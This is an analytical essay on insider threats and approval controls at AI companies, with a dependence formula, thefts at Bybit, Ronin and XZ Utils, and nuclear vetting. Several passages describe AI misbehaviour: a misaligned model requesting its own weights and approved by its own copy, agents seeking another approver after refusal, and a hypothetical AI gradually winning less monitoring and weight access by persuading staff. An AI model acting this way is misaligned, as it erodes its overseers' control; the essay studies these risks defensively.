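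FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA did cut its system administrators. Both findings can be true, since administrators are only some of the people with privileged access. But the public version of the audit blacks out the key numbers, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the cut came close to 90%.

The NSA pointed out that its staff's needs shifted daily with world events, which helps explain why access tends to grow. People have good reason to ask for more access when they take on a new task, but hardly anyone has a reason to give it back. NIST recommends regular reviews to remove any access that people can no longer justify.

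The auditors tested two-person access to rooms, which doesn't necessarily stop an administrator from copying files at a desk. A limit on how much one person could copy might have done more against bulk copying. Limited to a hundred documents a day, Snowden would have left with about 30,000 over those ten months, or 2% of the total, though he could still have chosen the most revealing ones.

These limits also stop whistleblowers. Snowden's disclosures started what Dark Reading called an unprecedented political debate about the scope and legality of US surveillance. An organisation that prevents staff from taking evidence out needs to give them a trustworthy way to report wrongdoing, ideally to someone outside their chain of command.

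### How much has anyone measured?

There is little evidence that access limits prevent insider harm. The NSA audit examined whether the agency had put its measures in place, but didn't measure whether they reduced leaks. Successful insider attacks are so rare that even a large organisation would struggle to detect a change in their frequency. It would also seldom learn of a recruit who gave up because he couldn't reach the file.

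Google's estimate is the nearest thing to a measured benefit. Czapiński and Wolafka describe how staff reviewed a sample of the company's reports on past outages and judged that the new controls would have prevented, or made less severe, about 13% of the outages they considered relevant. The savings were well above the cost of adopting the system, which supports the claim that such controls can pay for themselves. But staff made this judgement in hindsight, and the engineers who present it favour the system. The 13% also concerns outages, so it can't be applied to recruitment.

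Some measures need more evidence than others. A company can check directly whether an account can open the weights. It is much less certain whether a tired approver would catch a false request, and Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps without a culture that takes them seriously. The company could test approvers by planting false requests and counting how many they approve. It could also track how many people can act alone and how often they use the emergency procedure when there is no emergency, as Czapiński and Wolafka suggest.

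## When several approvers fail together

If two signers each have a 1% chance of agreeing to help a recruiter, the chance that both agree is one in 10,000 only if they decide independently. Colleagues rarely do, and a recruiter who has found an argument that works on one can try it on the other.

Let *c* be the chance that whatever won over the first person also wins over the second, no matter how hard the second usually is to recruit. If it doesn't, the second person still agrees with the ordinary probability *p*. The chance of recruiting both is then

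p(c + (1 − c)p)

With *p* at 1% and *c* at 20%, this comes to 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.21%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent decisions. Once the first person has agreed, the second agrees about 21% of the time instead of 1%.

| Chance that the same approach wins the second person (c) | Both agree at p = 1% | Both agree at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0025% |
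| 5% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.5% |

Dependence also changes which measures are worthwhile. Training that halves *p* cuts the joint risk fourfold if the signers are independent, but only halves the risk if *c* is 20%. Lowering *c* from 20% to 5% would cut the risk by a factor of three and a half without any training. If the approach that wins over the second signer also wins over the third, adding a third signature lowers the risk only from 0.208% to 0.200%, whereas a third independent signer would cut it a hundredfold.

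The 20% is a guess, and the true figure must depend on how people are recruited. A bribe that tempts an engineer with gambling debts may not interest her colleague, and a secret that can be used to blackmail one administrator usually can't be used against another. But a fake message from the head of IT can fool everyone who receives it, and a persuasive argument for a bad idea can convince them all. A second signature should therefore protect better against bribes and threats than against deception and persuasion. Warnings probably help more against deception and persuasion, which is a reason to use both measures.

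### Why colleagues agree with each other

An approver whom the recruiter has never contacted may still pass a bad request because he has worked beside the requester for years and likes her. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan warn managers about this "halo effect", in which people assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy.

Seniority can also make approvers fail together. If a junior engineer signs whatever the head of research sends him, a recruiter who wins over the head of research gets both signatures. Winning over the junior engineer wouldn't get the recruiter his boss's signature. A company can remove this dependence by sending senior people's requests to someone whose pay and promotion they don't control.

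People who rely on the same AI assistant can also fail together. Suppose an engineer asks the company's assistant whether a second data centre needs a copy of the model weights, and the answer is yes. To be careful, the approver pastes her request into the same assistant and asks whether it looks right, so he is checking her story against its own source. If the assistant is wrong, both of them will probably be wrong, and if it is the recruiter, it has reached both with one story.

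### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on at home to approve what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two accounts. Two other executives also had to sign, because no single person at Bybit could make such a transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times story. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned and told Zhou that all the ether was gone. The FBI (2025) holds North Korea responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion.

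The signers were using software from an outside supplier, Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes that software, says attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to put a disguised transaction in front of the signers. Bybit says that two outside firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The attackers therefore needed to compromise only one computer, at another company. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that they compromised several signers' devices, but it was published on the day of the theft, before anyone had finished these investigations.

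The false picture that made the transfer look right to one executive would make it look right to all of them, so nobody had to bribe them or change their minds. That put *c* close to 100%, and three signatures protected the money little better than one.

Bybit's signers had a second way to see the transaction, on their separate hardware devices. According to Fierman, an analyst cited in Communications of the ACM, they approved it without checking the full details there. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes, citing the New York Times, that Bybit had also kept using the software although it knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services. Zhou said afterwards that he should have paid more attention to this area.

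### Five keys at Ronin

Ronin, a network that handled money for players of the online game Axie Infinity, had an even stricter rule on paper. Any withdrawal needed signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions (Fortune, 2022). But Sky Mavis, the company that ran the network, controlled four of the nine.

A fifth signature belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, the DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf, to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems through one compromised employee and collected all five signatures on 23 March 2022. They took ether and digital dollars worth around $540 million at the time.

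The rule required five approvals, but in practice Sky Mavis and any one other approver could meet it, and the forgotten permission let Sky Mavis meet it alone. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five signatures because some validators had fallen behind or got stuck, so a higher threshold might have delayed ordinary withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight, blamed the small number of validators and promised to add more. The higher threshold would have stopped this attack, because the thieves would have needed three more signatures. Extra validators help only if separate organisations run them. If one company ran fifty out of a hundred, an attacker who got into its systems would have fifty signatures.

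Both thefts show that a system can require many signatures and still leave an attacker only a few things to defeat. An AI company would make the same mistake if it required two approvals to copy its weights but let a single administrator reset both approvers' logins. Because both thefts began with stolen access to computers, they don't show how often a recruiter could persuade two people.

### When more people make things worse

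Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one thing defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through a part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

Sagan's warning about nuclear guards goes further, arguing that an added safeguard can itself be the common cause. Ghaffarzadegan illustrates this with aircraft engines. A plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire, which can bring down the plane even if the other engines are working. In Sagan's argument, the fire corresponds to a guard who secretly works for the attackers. The *Worst Practices Guide* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This doesn't mean that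 guards are easier to recruit than other people, because they may make up much of the staff with unsupervised access at such sites.

This point applies only partly to approvers, because one corrupt approver can't complete an action that needs two, whereas one corrupt guard may be able to open a door alone. Requiring another signature therefore doesn't give the recruiter anyone new who can act alone, although allowing more people to sign does give him more people to try.

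Sagan's other two mechanisms apply directly to signatures. One is social shirking, his term for slacking when others share the job. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 80% of bad requests. If adding a second reviewer makes both less careful, so that each catches only 50%, together they catch only 75%, even if their lapses are independent. Ghaffarzadegan adds a related effect from psychology, pluralistic ignorance, in which people decide that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. An approver who sees that a colleague has already signed may take that as reassurance.

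More than a hundred people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash, but he offers no evidence of what the reviewers were thinking, and each may have been looking at a different part of the spacecraft.

The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel safer. A company that introduces a two-person rule might feel safe letting two hundred people request copies of the weights instead of twenty. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation didn't make security decline on its own, but it made it easy for an insider to cause a decline. Shirking made the insider problem worse. The simulation works out what follows from Sagan's assumptions, so it can't confirm that real guards behave this way.

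Sagan's critics accept his mechanisms more readily than his pessimism. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and that Apostolakis doubted whether guards resemble spare engines, since a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Bunn argued that a larger force can survive a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but with twenty guards one traitor should make little difference. Bunn also noted that Sagan never recommended against hiring more guards.

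Bunn's point applies to approvers only when the honest ones can overrule the others. If any two of twenty approvers can approve a request, the other eighteen can overrule that pair only if the company notifies them and gives them time to object.

### Tired approvers

Norman adds that when security measures get in the way of work, the most dedicated staff defeat them, for example by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. Two engineers who trust each other and have a deadline can defeat an approval rule in a similar way, by each agreeing to sign whatever the other sends.

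The clearest evidence on routine approval comes from people who supervise AI agents, many of which ask permission before risky steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability: users get so used to the prompts that they approve without looking. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person supposed to be checking an agent is usually also trying to get her own work done with it.

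*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, which some people do because they tire of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

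Even approvers who read a prompt may not stop much. In an experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved an agent's actions case by case let through 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. If two such people had to approve and their mistakes were unrelated, about 16% would get through. With *c* at 20%, 21% would. Fatigue probably raises *c*, because a request that looks routine to one tired approver will look routine to the next. A recruiter can also tire approvers deliberately. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

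One remedy is to ask approvers less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a person more requests can make a system less safe, because a malicious request may arrive after three hundred harmless ones. Suppose a filter passes on only the riskiest requests, including 80% of the bad ones, and an alert approver rejects 90% of the bad requests he sees. The company then stops 72% of all bad requests. If it sends him everything, he may be so tired that he stops only 40%.

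The filter has to be good, though. In the same experiment on permission policies, some participants wrote their own rules about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 people whose results counted, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of them wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points, but the researchers found much the same after adding more participants. A security team should therefore decide which requests to skip, and test its choices, instead of leaving each engineer to write her own exceptions.

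Frequent approval isn't always careless. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching the work itself instead of the prompts. That is reasonable when someone can undo a mistake, but much less so when the request is to copy the model's weights. Such requests should be rare, so approvers have no reason to tire of reviewing them.

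### Making a second opinion independent

Choosing approvers from different teams helps when friendship or a shared boss would otherwise make them fail together. It would not have helped Bybit if the new approvers had looked at the same false screen. Bybit's approvers needed information that reached them by a route neither the requester nor the usual software controlled.

Approvers also have to use that information, and a busy person may skip an optional check. The system could require the approver to type in the destination from the second source before signing, so that a mismatch blocks the request. This works against deception, but an approver who has come to believe that the model deserves to be free will type in the right address and approve anyway.

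Assigning approvers at random keeps a requester from choosing a friend, but it does little against a recruiter who has already reached the whole staff with the same message, because any approver the software picks will have heard it. An AI assistant used across a company could reach everyone this way.

Shirking and deference need a different remedy, because the approver may suspect something and still sign. Refusing means an awkward conversation with a colleague, whereas if he approves, he will probably never hear about it again. If the company already plants false requests to test approvers, it can make refusing easier by thanking the people who catch them and never penalising an honest refusal that turns out to be mistaken. Paying a bonus for every refusal would go too far, because it would reward approvers for blocking good requests.

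Bunn proposed studying guards with mock attacks, but warned that guards always know when a test is under way, so a test may not reveal their usual shirking. Planted requests avoid that problem if nobody can tell them from real ones. The company should tell staff that it runs such tests and make sure that approving a planted request never triggers a real transfer.

A refusal should also apply to other requests that serve the same purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another path when a user denies them permission. If one engineer stops an agent from copying the weights, it might ask another for permission to back up the whole disk that holds them. The second engineer needs to see the first refusal, because otherwise the agent can still choose its approver.

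### AI systems as approvers

An AI reviewer would avoid some of these failures. It could read the three-hundredth request as closely as the first, and it has no friendship with the requester or boss to please. In the myNetwork case, the student consulted a Claude chatbot about malware that another Claude model had written, but he had also run the code himself, so it is unclear how much credit the chatbot deserves.

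AI reviewers have their own common causes of failure, however. Developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods, and researchers have found that they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

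*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found something similar when nine models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another. The panel was equivalent to only about two or three independent votes, however many judges the researchers added, and it did not meaningfully beat its best member.

Some of these results fit the formula for joint recruitment. If two reviewers are equally likely to make a mistake, *c* equals the correlation between their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.24 between different models used as judges, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. The table assumes each reviewer passes 10% of bad requests.

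| Pair of AI reviewers | Correlation | Bad requests that both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| Different models | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Two training runs of one model | 0.36 to 0.39 | 4.2% to 4.5% |

A less accurate human could be the better partner. Someone who passes 20% of bad requests, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI reviewer's, would reduce the share that both approve to 2%. The mistakes are more likely to stay unrelated if the human decides before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. Otherwise he may relax, as Sagan's guards do, and confirm that verdict.

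Buying the second model from another developer may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors matched more closely among models that share a developer or a basic design, and also among more accurate models. A company that picks the best two models on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the advantage of mixing model families differed between the two datasets. A company should measure how much the models' errors overlap on its own planted requests instead of relying on their having different developers.

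Instead of taking a majority vote, the company could also let any single reviewer block a request. The Colombian results suggest this approach, since at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But it would delay legitimate work. If each of fifteen reviewers independently refused 2% of good requests by mistake, the company would block about 26% of them. Giving two or three reviewers a veto would be more practical, with a human examining each refusal.

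All these measurements come from ordinary test questions. An attacker could instead try dozens of versions of a false request on publicly available models, then send the one that fools the most models. The overlap on such a request could be far higher than 0.24.

An AI reviewer may also have a goal of its own. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as possible insiders, test them under hostile conditions and monitor them continuously. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in a staged test doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. But if a misaligned model requests a copy of its own weights and the reviewer is another copy of that model, both may have the goal of getting the request approved. The reviewer could then approve it without making a mistake, and *c* could be close to 100%.

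For the most dangerous actions, letting an AI reviewer refuse requests is safer than letting its approval replace one of the two human signatures. If the AI is corrupt or easily fooled, the company still has the protection of two human approvers, as long as they haven't come to rely on the AI.

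## People whose influence is hard to divide

A company can require two signatures before anyone copies its model weights, but its chief executive can probably abolish the requirement. An engineer who understands a program better than anyone else can get a change past a reviewer who can't follow it. The administrator of the approval system can add a friend to the list of approvers, and a widely respected scientist can persuade her colleagues to skip a safety test without needing access to any system. The most serious objection to relying on access limits is that these people's leverage comes from authority, knowledge or reputation, which a company can't revoke as it would a password.

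### Executives who can change the rules

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a handful of people could use AI to seize a country, treats senior executives as the most dangerous insiders at an AI company. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. As models approach that level, companies will restrict who may use them, which looks like least privilege. But a chief executive could demand access without monitoring, arguing that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risks, and employees would find it hard to stop him. If AI systems then take over the research, the company will no longer need most of the engineers who have access today, and the access list could shrink from twenty people to two.

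Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. An AI workforce that obeys one person would remove that check.

Forethought focuses mainly on leaders with their own ambitions, but a recruiter could use a leader's power by winning that leader over. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that defence officials will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. An adviser with a hidden goal could make the same suggestion, and he might never question whose interests it served.

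Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review all the code. The company would store a checksum of the finished weights in several safe places to detect tampering. Outside the chain of command, an independent board would oversee the executives, auditors would inspect the models and training data, and staff would have secure channels for reporting wrongdoing and protection from retaliation.

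Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these checks. Companies can drop an internal policy as easily as they adopt it. Laws and contracts last longer because someone outside the company has to agree to change them, and it is harder to justify scrapping a measure that barely slows researchers. Forethought also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power if a chance arose but wouldn't work to create one. That is less reassuring when the recruiter is an AI adviser, which could keep looking for chances and point them out.

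Each outside check also has a gap. A board learns much of what it knows from the executive it is supposed to oversee. If each of five directors independently has an even chance of accepting a bad proposal from a chief executive they trust, a majority will accept it half the time, so the board only halves the risk. Directors would probably do better if the auditors reported to them without the executive in the room. Auditors can miss what happens between visits, and a checksum can't reveal a hidden loyalty that someone trained into the model before the company computed the checksum. Protection for dissenters does little at a company that has replaced most of its staff with AI, because few people are left who might dissent.

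A delay on loosening access rules would be easy to add. The chief executive could tighten access at once, but an order to loosen it would take effect only after a week, and the system would automatically notify the board and the auditors. That would give him time to hear from people the recruiter had not reached. The delay would do little good if he could also order an engineer to remove it.

### A volunteer under pressure

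XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with others' help, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from someone using the name Jia Tan to October 2021. That contribution was small and harmless, and Jia Tan went on to make more.

In April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin apologised for being slow, and on 8 June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens replied that he was sorry but "the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling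 Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by December Tan could change the code directly. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that the complainers were sock puppets, false identities created to pressure Collin.

Co-maintainers could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). In February 2024, Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it about five weeks later, after it had entered test versions of two major Linux systems, Debian and Fedora.

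The usual advice to a project that depends on one person is to find a second. Here the attackers gave Collin that advice, then supplied the second person. Requiring Collin to approve all of Tan's changes might not have prevented the attack. Tan hid the malicious code in test files that nobody was likely to read closely, and added the part that activated it only to the finished release. Another of Tan's changes disabled a security feature through a tiny typing error. Collin is recorded as the person who entered that change, and he probably missed the error.

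A second maintainer therefore helps most when someone other than the exhausted first one chooses them. A foundation could lend the project an engineer whose identity it has checked, and it can also deal with the pressure on the maintainer. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a similar takeover attempt, which the OpenJS Foundation intercepted after one of its councils received suspicious emails. Council members can discuss their suspicions with each other, while a person working alone has only his own judgement. SC Media reports that even the outside reviewer in the myNetwork case began to doubt himself when two fake accounts contradicted him.

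XZ still depends heavily on Collin. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (2024) records that he published clean versions in May 2024 and opened a donation account the following January. FreeBSD's *ChangeLog* (2026) shows that he was preparing a new version on 31 March 2026. The project's website, Tukaani, describes XZ as "mostly a single-person project", with Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, as supporting maintainer.

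Other projects have handed control to attackers. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists 18 cases and traces two of them, possibly three, to such a handover. XZ was one. In another, the attacker bought the web address and code account of the polyfill.io service. The survey advises against handing over control, but notes that this leads back to the old problem of how to sustain the people who maintain free software.

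AI may make it quicker to earn a maintainer's trust. In February 2026, an AI agent called Kai Gritun sent more than a hundred proposed changes to 95 projects, and 22 of them accepted some, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *אין לנו כלים להתמודד* (2026), an Israeli news report based on findings by the security firm Socket. The report mentions no harm from the changes. The agent's account was about two weeks old at most, whereas Tan had needed more than a year to reach a position of trust in one project. Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, says in Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026) that his team has since seen coordinated fake accounts endorse bad changes elsewhere. Language models have made such accounts much easier to create, but checking whether a contributor is genuine takes a maintainer at least as long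 as before.

AI companies may have experts in a similar position. If only one engineer fully understands the program that trains the newest model, a colleague who has to approve her changes can catch only superficial mistakes. The company can pay someone else to learn the program, but that could take months, and until then it has to rely on her judgement.

### Administrators who control the alarms

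Jia Tan also gained influence over how people reported problems. In November 2022, Collin changed the project's address for bug reports to one that reached both of them. In March 2023, Tan changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service for free software so that its reports on XZ went to Tan. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's web page to a site under Tan's control. A user who noticed something odd and followed the instructions would have alerted the attacker. Freund instead told Debian and a private mailing list for people who prepare Linux systems, and then posted a public warning.

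Inside a company, an administrator can have the same kind of power. He may decide who receives the alarm when an engineer downloads the weights, reset lost logins, or update the list of approvers. If he can do any of these alone, a recruiter who wins him over doesn't need to approach the approvers. The company can also require two signatures to change the list, but somebody has to administer that requirement. A few people will still need to hold the master keys or have physical access to the machines, though the company can limit their number and split the keys between them.

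It helps to send every alarm to at least one place that the administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor, and to keep backups in such a place too. Collin says that Tan only ever had access to what the project kept on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the original website and its copy of the code, so he could move the project back there. This made recovery easier, though his sole control would have been a weakness if the attackers had won him over completely.

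Rotating administrators is another check, because someone who takes over for a month may notice that an alarm goes to a colleague's private address and ask why. But rotation also gives more people access. If twelve administrators serve a month each and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help, a recruiter who approaches all twelve has an 11% chance of success, compared with 1% if he approaches a single permanent administrator once. Rotation is worth that risk only if a newcomer would probably discover the damage in time, or if no administrator can do much in a month.

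### Many small concessions

Access limits help least when nobody breaks a rule. In Dassanayake and colleagues' gradual scenario, an AI system doing safety research asks for a little more freedom at a time. The first two steps in the table are invented, and the last two follow the paper.

| What the AI system asks for | The reason it gives | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access to old test results | It can avoid repeating experiments | Very little |
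| A memory of past conversations | Researchers won't have to explain things twice | Some privacy, since the system can learn what moves each person |
| Less monitoring | Monitoring delays work that could prevent suffering | A record of what the system does |
| Access to its own weights | It can find flaws that indirect tests miss | The main barrier to its copying or changing itself |

When researchers hesitate over the monitoring, the imagined system asks, "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" It adapts its appeals to each person's motives. It may also encourage staff to see rigorous testing as timid, competitors as dangerously close and regulators as opponents. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that engineers can patch a technical flaw, but a change in the values of the people responsible for safety is much harder to reverse.

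An ordinary approval rule would probably not catch this, because each request has a sensible reason and both signers may sincerely agree with it. Software that looks for unusual events may also miss it, because the persuasion looks like helpful work.

A rule that adds up the concessions has a better chance of working. If each concession removes 5% of the remaining checks, only 36% are left after twenty. A limit of 10% per request would block none of them, but a limit of 10% a year would block the third. Real safeguards are hard to measure on a single scale, so people who don't work with the system could instead list everything it can do now that it couldn't do a year ago, and ask whether they would have granted it all at once. The company could also forbid the system from ever having its own weights, and let only those people lift the ban.

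None of this applies to an opinion. Imagine a committee of nine that decides by majority whether to drop a safety test, where each member has a 1% chance of being persuaded by the recruiter. If they decide independently, the chance that the recruiter persuades at least five is about 1 in 80 million. If three members always vote with a respected engineer on the committee, the recruiter needs to persuade only her and one of the other five, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000. Asking members to write down their views before she speaks would reduce this deference, but it wouldn't protect them from an assistant that had spent months making the same case to all nine.

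Dassanayake and colleagues suggest looking for such shifts through anonymous feedback from across the organisation and interviews with individual employees. For example, a company could ask everyone each quarter whether the assistant needs less monitoring, and compare the answers from teams that use it heavily with those from teams that rarely do. A gap wouldn't prove manipulation, since heavy users may know more about how reliable the assistant is, and they may be right. Some safety tests are a waste of time, and a company that treated every change of mind as recruitment would never improve its tests. The company could ask someone who hasn't used the assistant to examine the evidence, and protect the job of anyone who argues against the prevailing view. But job protection only helps if someone still disagrees, and the assistant may have persuaded the potential dissenters too.

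### Intensive protection for a few people

Attackers already single out people with unusual influence. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* (2026) describes how North Korean hackers spent weeks cultivating a maintainer of Axios, a widely used web software package. They impersonated a company, set up a fake Slack workspace and staged a Microsoft Teams call, during which he installed what looked like an update but gave them control of his computer. They then used his access to put malware into packages with more than 100 million downloads a week. The same campaign targeted the creators of several other popular packages.

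The registry that distributes these packages had recently tightened its rules on logins and publishing. VentureBeat (2026) says those reforms strengthened everything except the maintainer's account, which remained the single point of failure.

If a recruiter can identify these people, so can the people who depend on them. A company that spends $100 on training each of a thousand employees could instead spend $10,000 on each of the ten with the most leverage. That could pay for a login device that doesn't work on fake websites, a separate computer for the most sensitive work, and a security adviser who checks any unexpected approach the same day. Help Net Security quotes Robinson's advice to confirm unusual requests through a separate, known channel, which is easier for someone who has an adviser to call. For a maintainer in Collin's position, the best protection might have been paid help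 with the work, because he was already overloaded and a course on manipulation would have taken more of his time.

It is uncertain how much this could achieve. If *p* is 1%, a recruiter who approaches all ten succeeds 9.6% of the time. Halving *p* lowers that to 4.9%. Lowering the recruiter's success rate to 1% would take a tenfold reduction in *p*, and none of the trials of warnings or training came close to that.

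Selective protection can also miss people. A junior engineer gains leverage by taking over the program that builds each release, so the company has to keep its list of people to protect up to date. It also has to keep the list secret, because a recruiter could use it to choose targets. Executives pose a different problem. An adviser whom the chief executive can dismiss may be afraid to tell him that his favourite AI system is manipulating him, so that adviser should report to the board.

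### What is left to hardening

Even with all these checks, a company depends on the judgement of the few people who can change its highest rules or who hold its last keys. Intensive protection makes sense for such a small group. A sole maintainer needs it too, at least until someone trustworthy can share the work.

Protecting employees' opinions is a much larger job, because every employee who works with an AI system can come to share its view of what is safe. Only making the whole workforce harder to influence can address that directly. The warning Orchinik and Rand tested is an encouraging start, but their participants had no reason to trust the chatbot. An employee may have relied on the same assistant every day for six months, and nobody has tested whether a warning still works after that.

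## What nuclear sites and biological laboratories show

Nuclear sites have used both strategies for decades. They vet the people who handle bomb material and try to make sure nobody handles it alone. American laboratories that keep dangerous germs tightened their rules after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Insiders have caused serious harm in both fields despite the safeguards of the time.

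### Checks on nuclear staff

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives, or with plutonium and enriched uranium in the amounts that need the strictest protection. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), the rule that set it up, merged two older programmes. According to the department's *What is the HRP?*, members must already hold a high-level security clearance and must requalify every twelve months. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report worrying signs in themselves and their colleagues, such as unusual stress or repeated money trouble.

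A supervisor who has good reason to doubt an employee's reliability must immediately take them off sensitive work and keep them out of the area, even if escorted. Removal doesn't by itself reduce the employee's pay, so people have less reason to hide a drinking problem. An official then reinstates the employee, asks for something like rehabilitation before doing so, or revokes the certification. The employee can ask for a hearing, after which an under secretary makes the final decision, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile.

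The US federal regulation *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* sets out a lighter system. It applies to anyone who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could affect safety through a computer, even from outside the plant.

| | Human Reliability Program | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological check | Interview every year, written test every third year | Written test before access, and a new assessment within five years for the most sensitive jobs |
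| Criminal and financial record | Security file reviewed every year | New check within five years, or three for the most sensitive jobs |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |
| Who decides | The department's site manager or a deputy | An official who works for the plant's operator |

The people in the most sensitive jobs at a nuclear power plant include reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and the managers who approve other people's access. The same rule requires a plant to keep a list of who may enter each vital area, and the manager who directs their work must reapprove it at least every 31 days. This addresses the problem the NSA failed to solve, where the number of people with special access kept rising.

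Another US rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires some nuclear operators to list every job in which a person "working alone" could steal nuclear material or endanger the public through sabotage. The list also includes jobs whose holder could do so by ordering or coercing someone else. Vetting therefore extends to managers who never touch the material.

Neither the department's guide nor the power-plant rule states how many people lose their access. In the last fifteen years of the Cold War, the US military's equivalent programme for nuclear weapons disqualified thousands of people each year, a few per cent of its members. Many had problems with drugs, alcohol or discipline. Removing them was probably sensible for safety alone, but nobody can say how many would have stolen or sabotaged anything, or agreed to help someone who wanted to.

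### Two people watching each other

The US military doesn't leave anyone alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile control centre, two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), voluntary guidance for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes what a two-person rule for nuclear material needs to work. Both people should have a clear view of each other and of the material. Each must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong step, and be able to report it in time for someone to intervene. Managers should rotate the pairs, because old friends may stop paying attention.

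The IAEA treats checks on whether staff are trustworthy as one layer of security among many. It lets each government decide how to do them, but wants them to be more frequent and thorough for a network administrator than for someone in human resources. Sites should also divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have everything needed for a theft. Material accounting is a further check, in which sites record how much material is in each place and then measure it. A thief can try to defeat this by repeatedly taking amounts too small for the instruments to detect.

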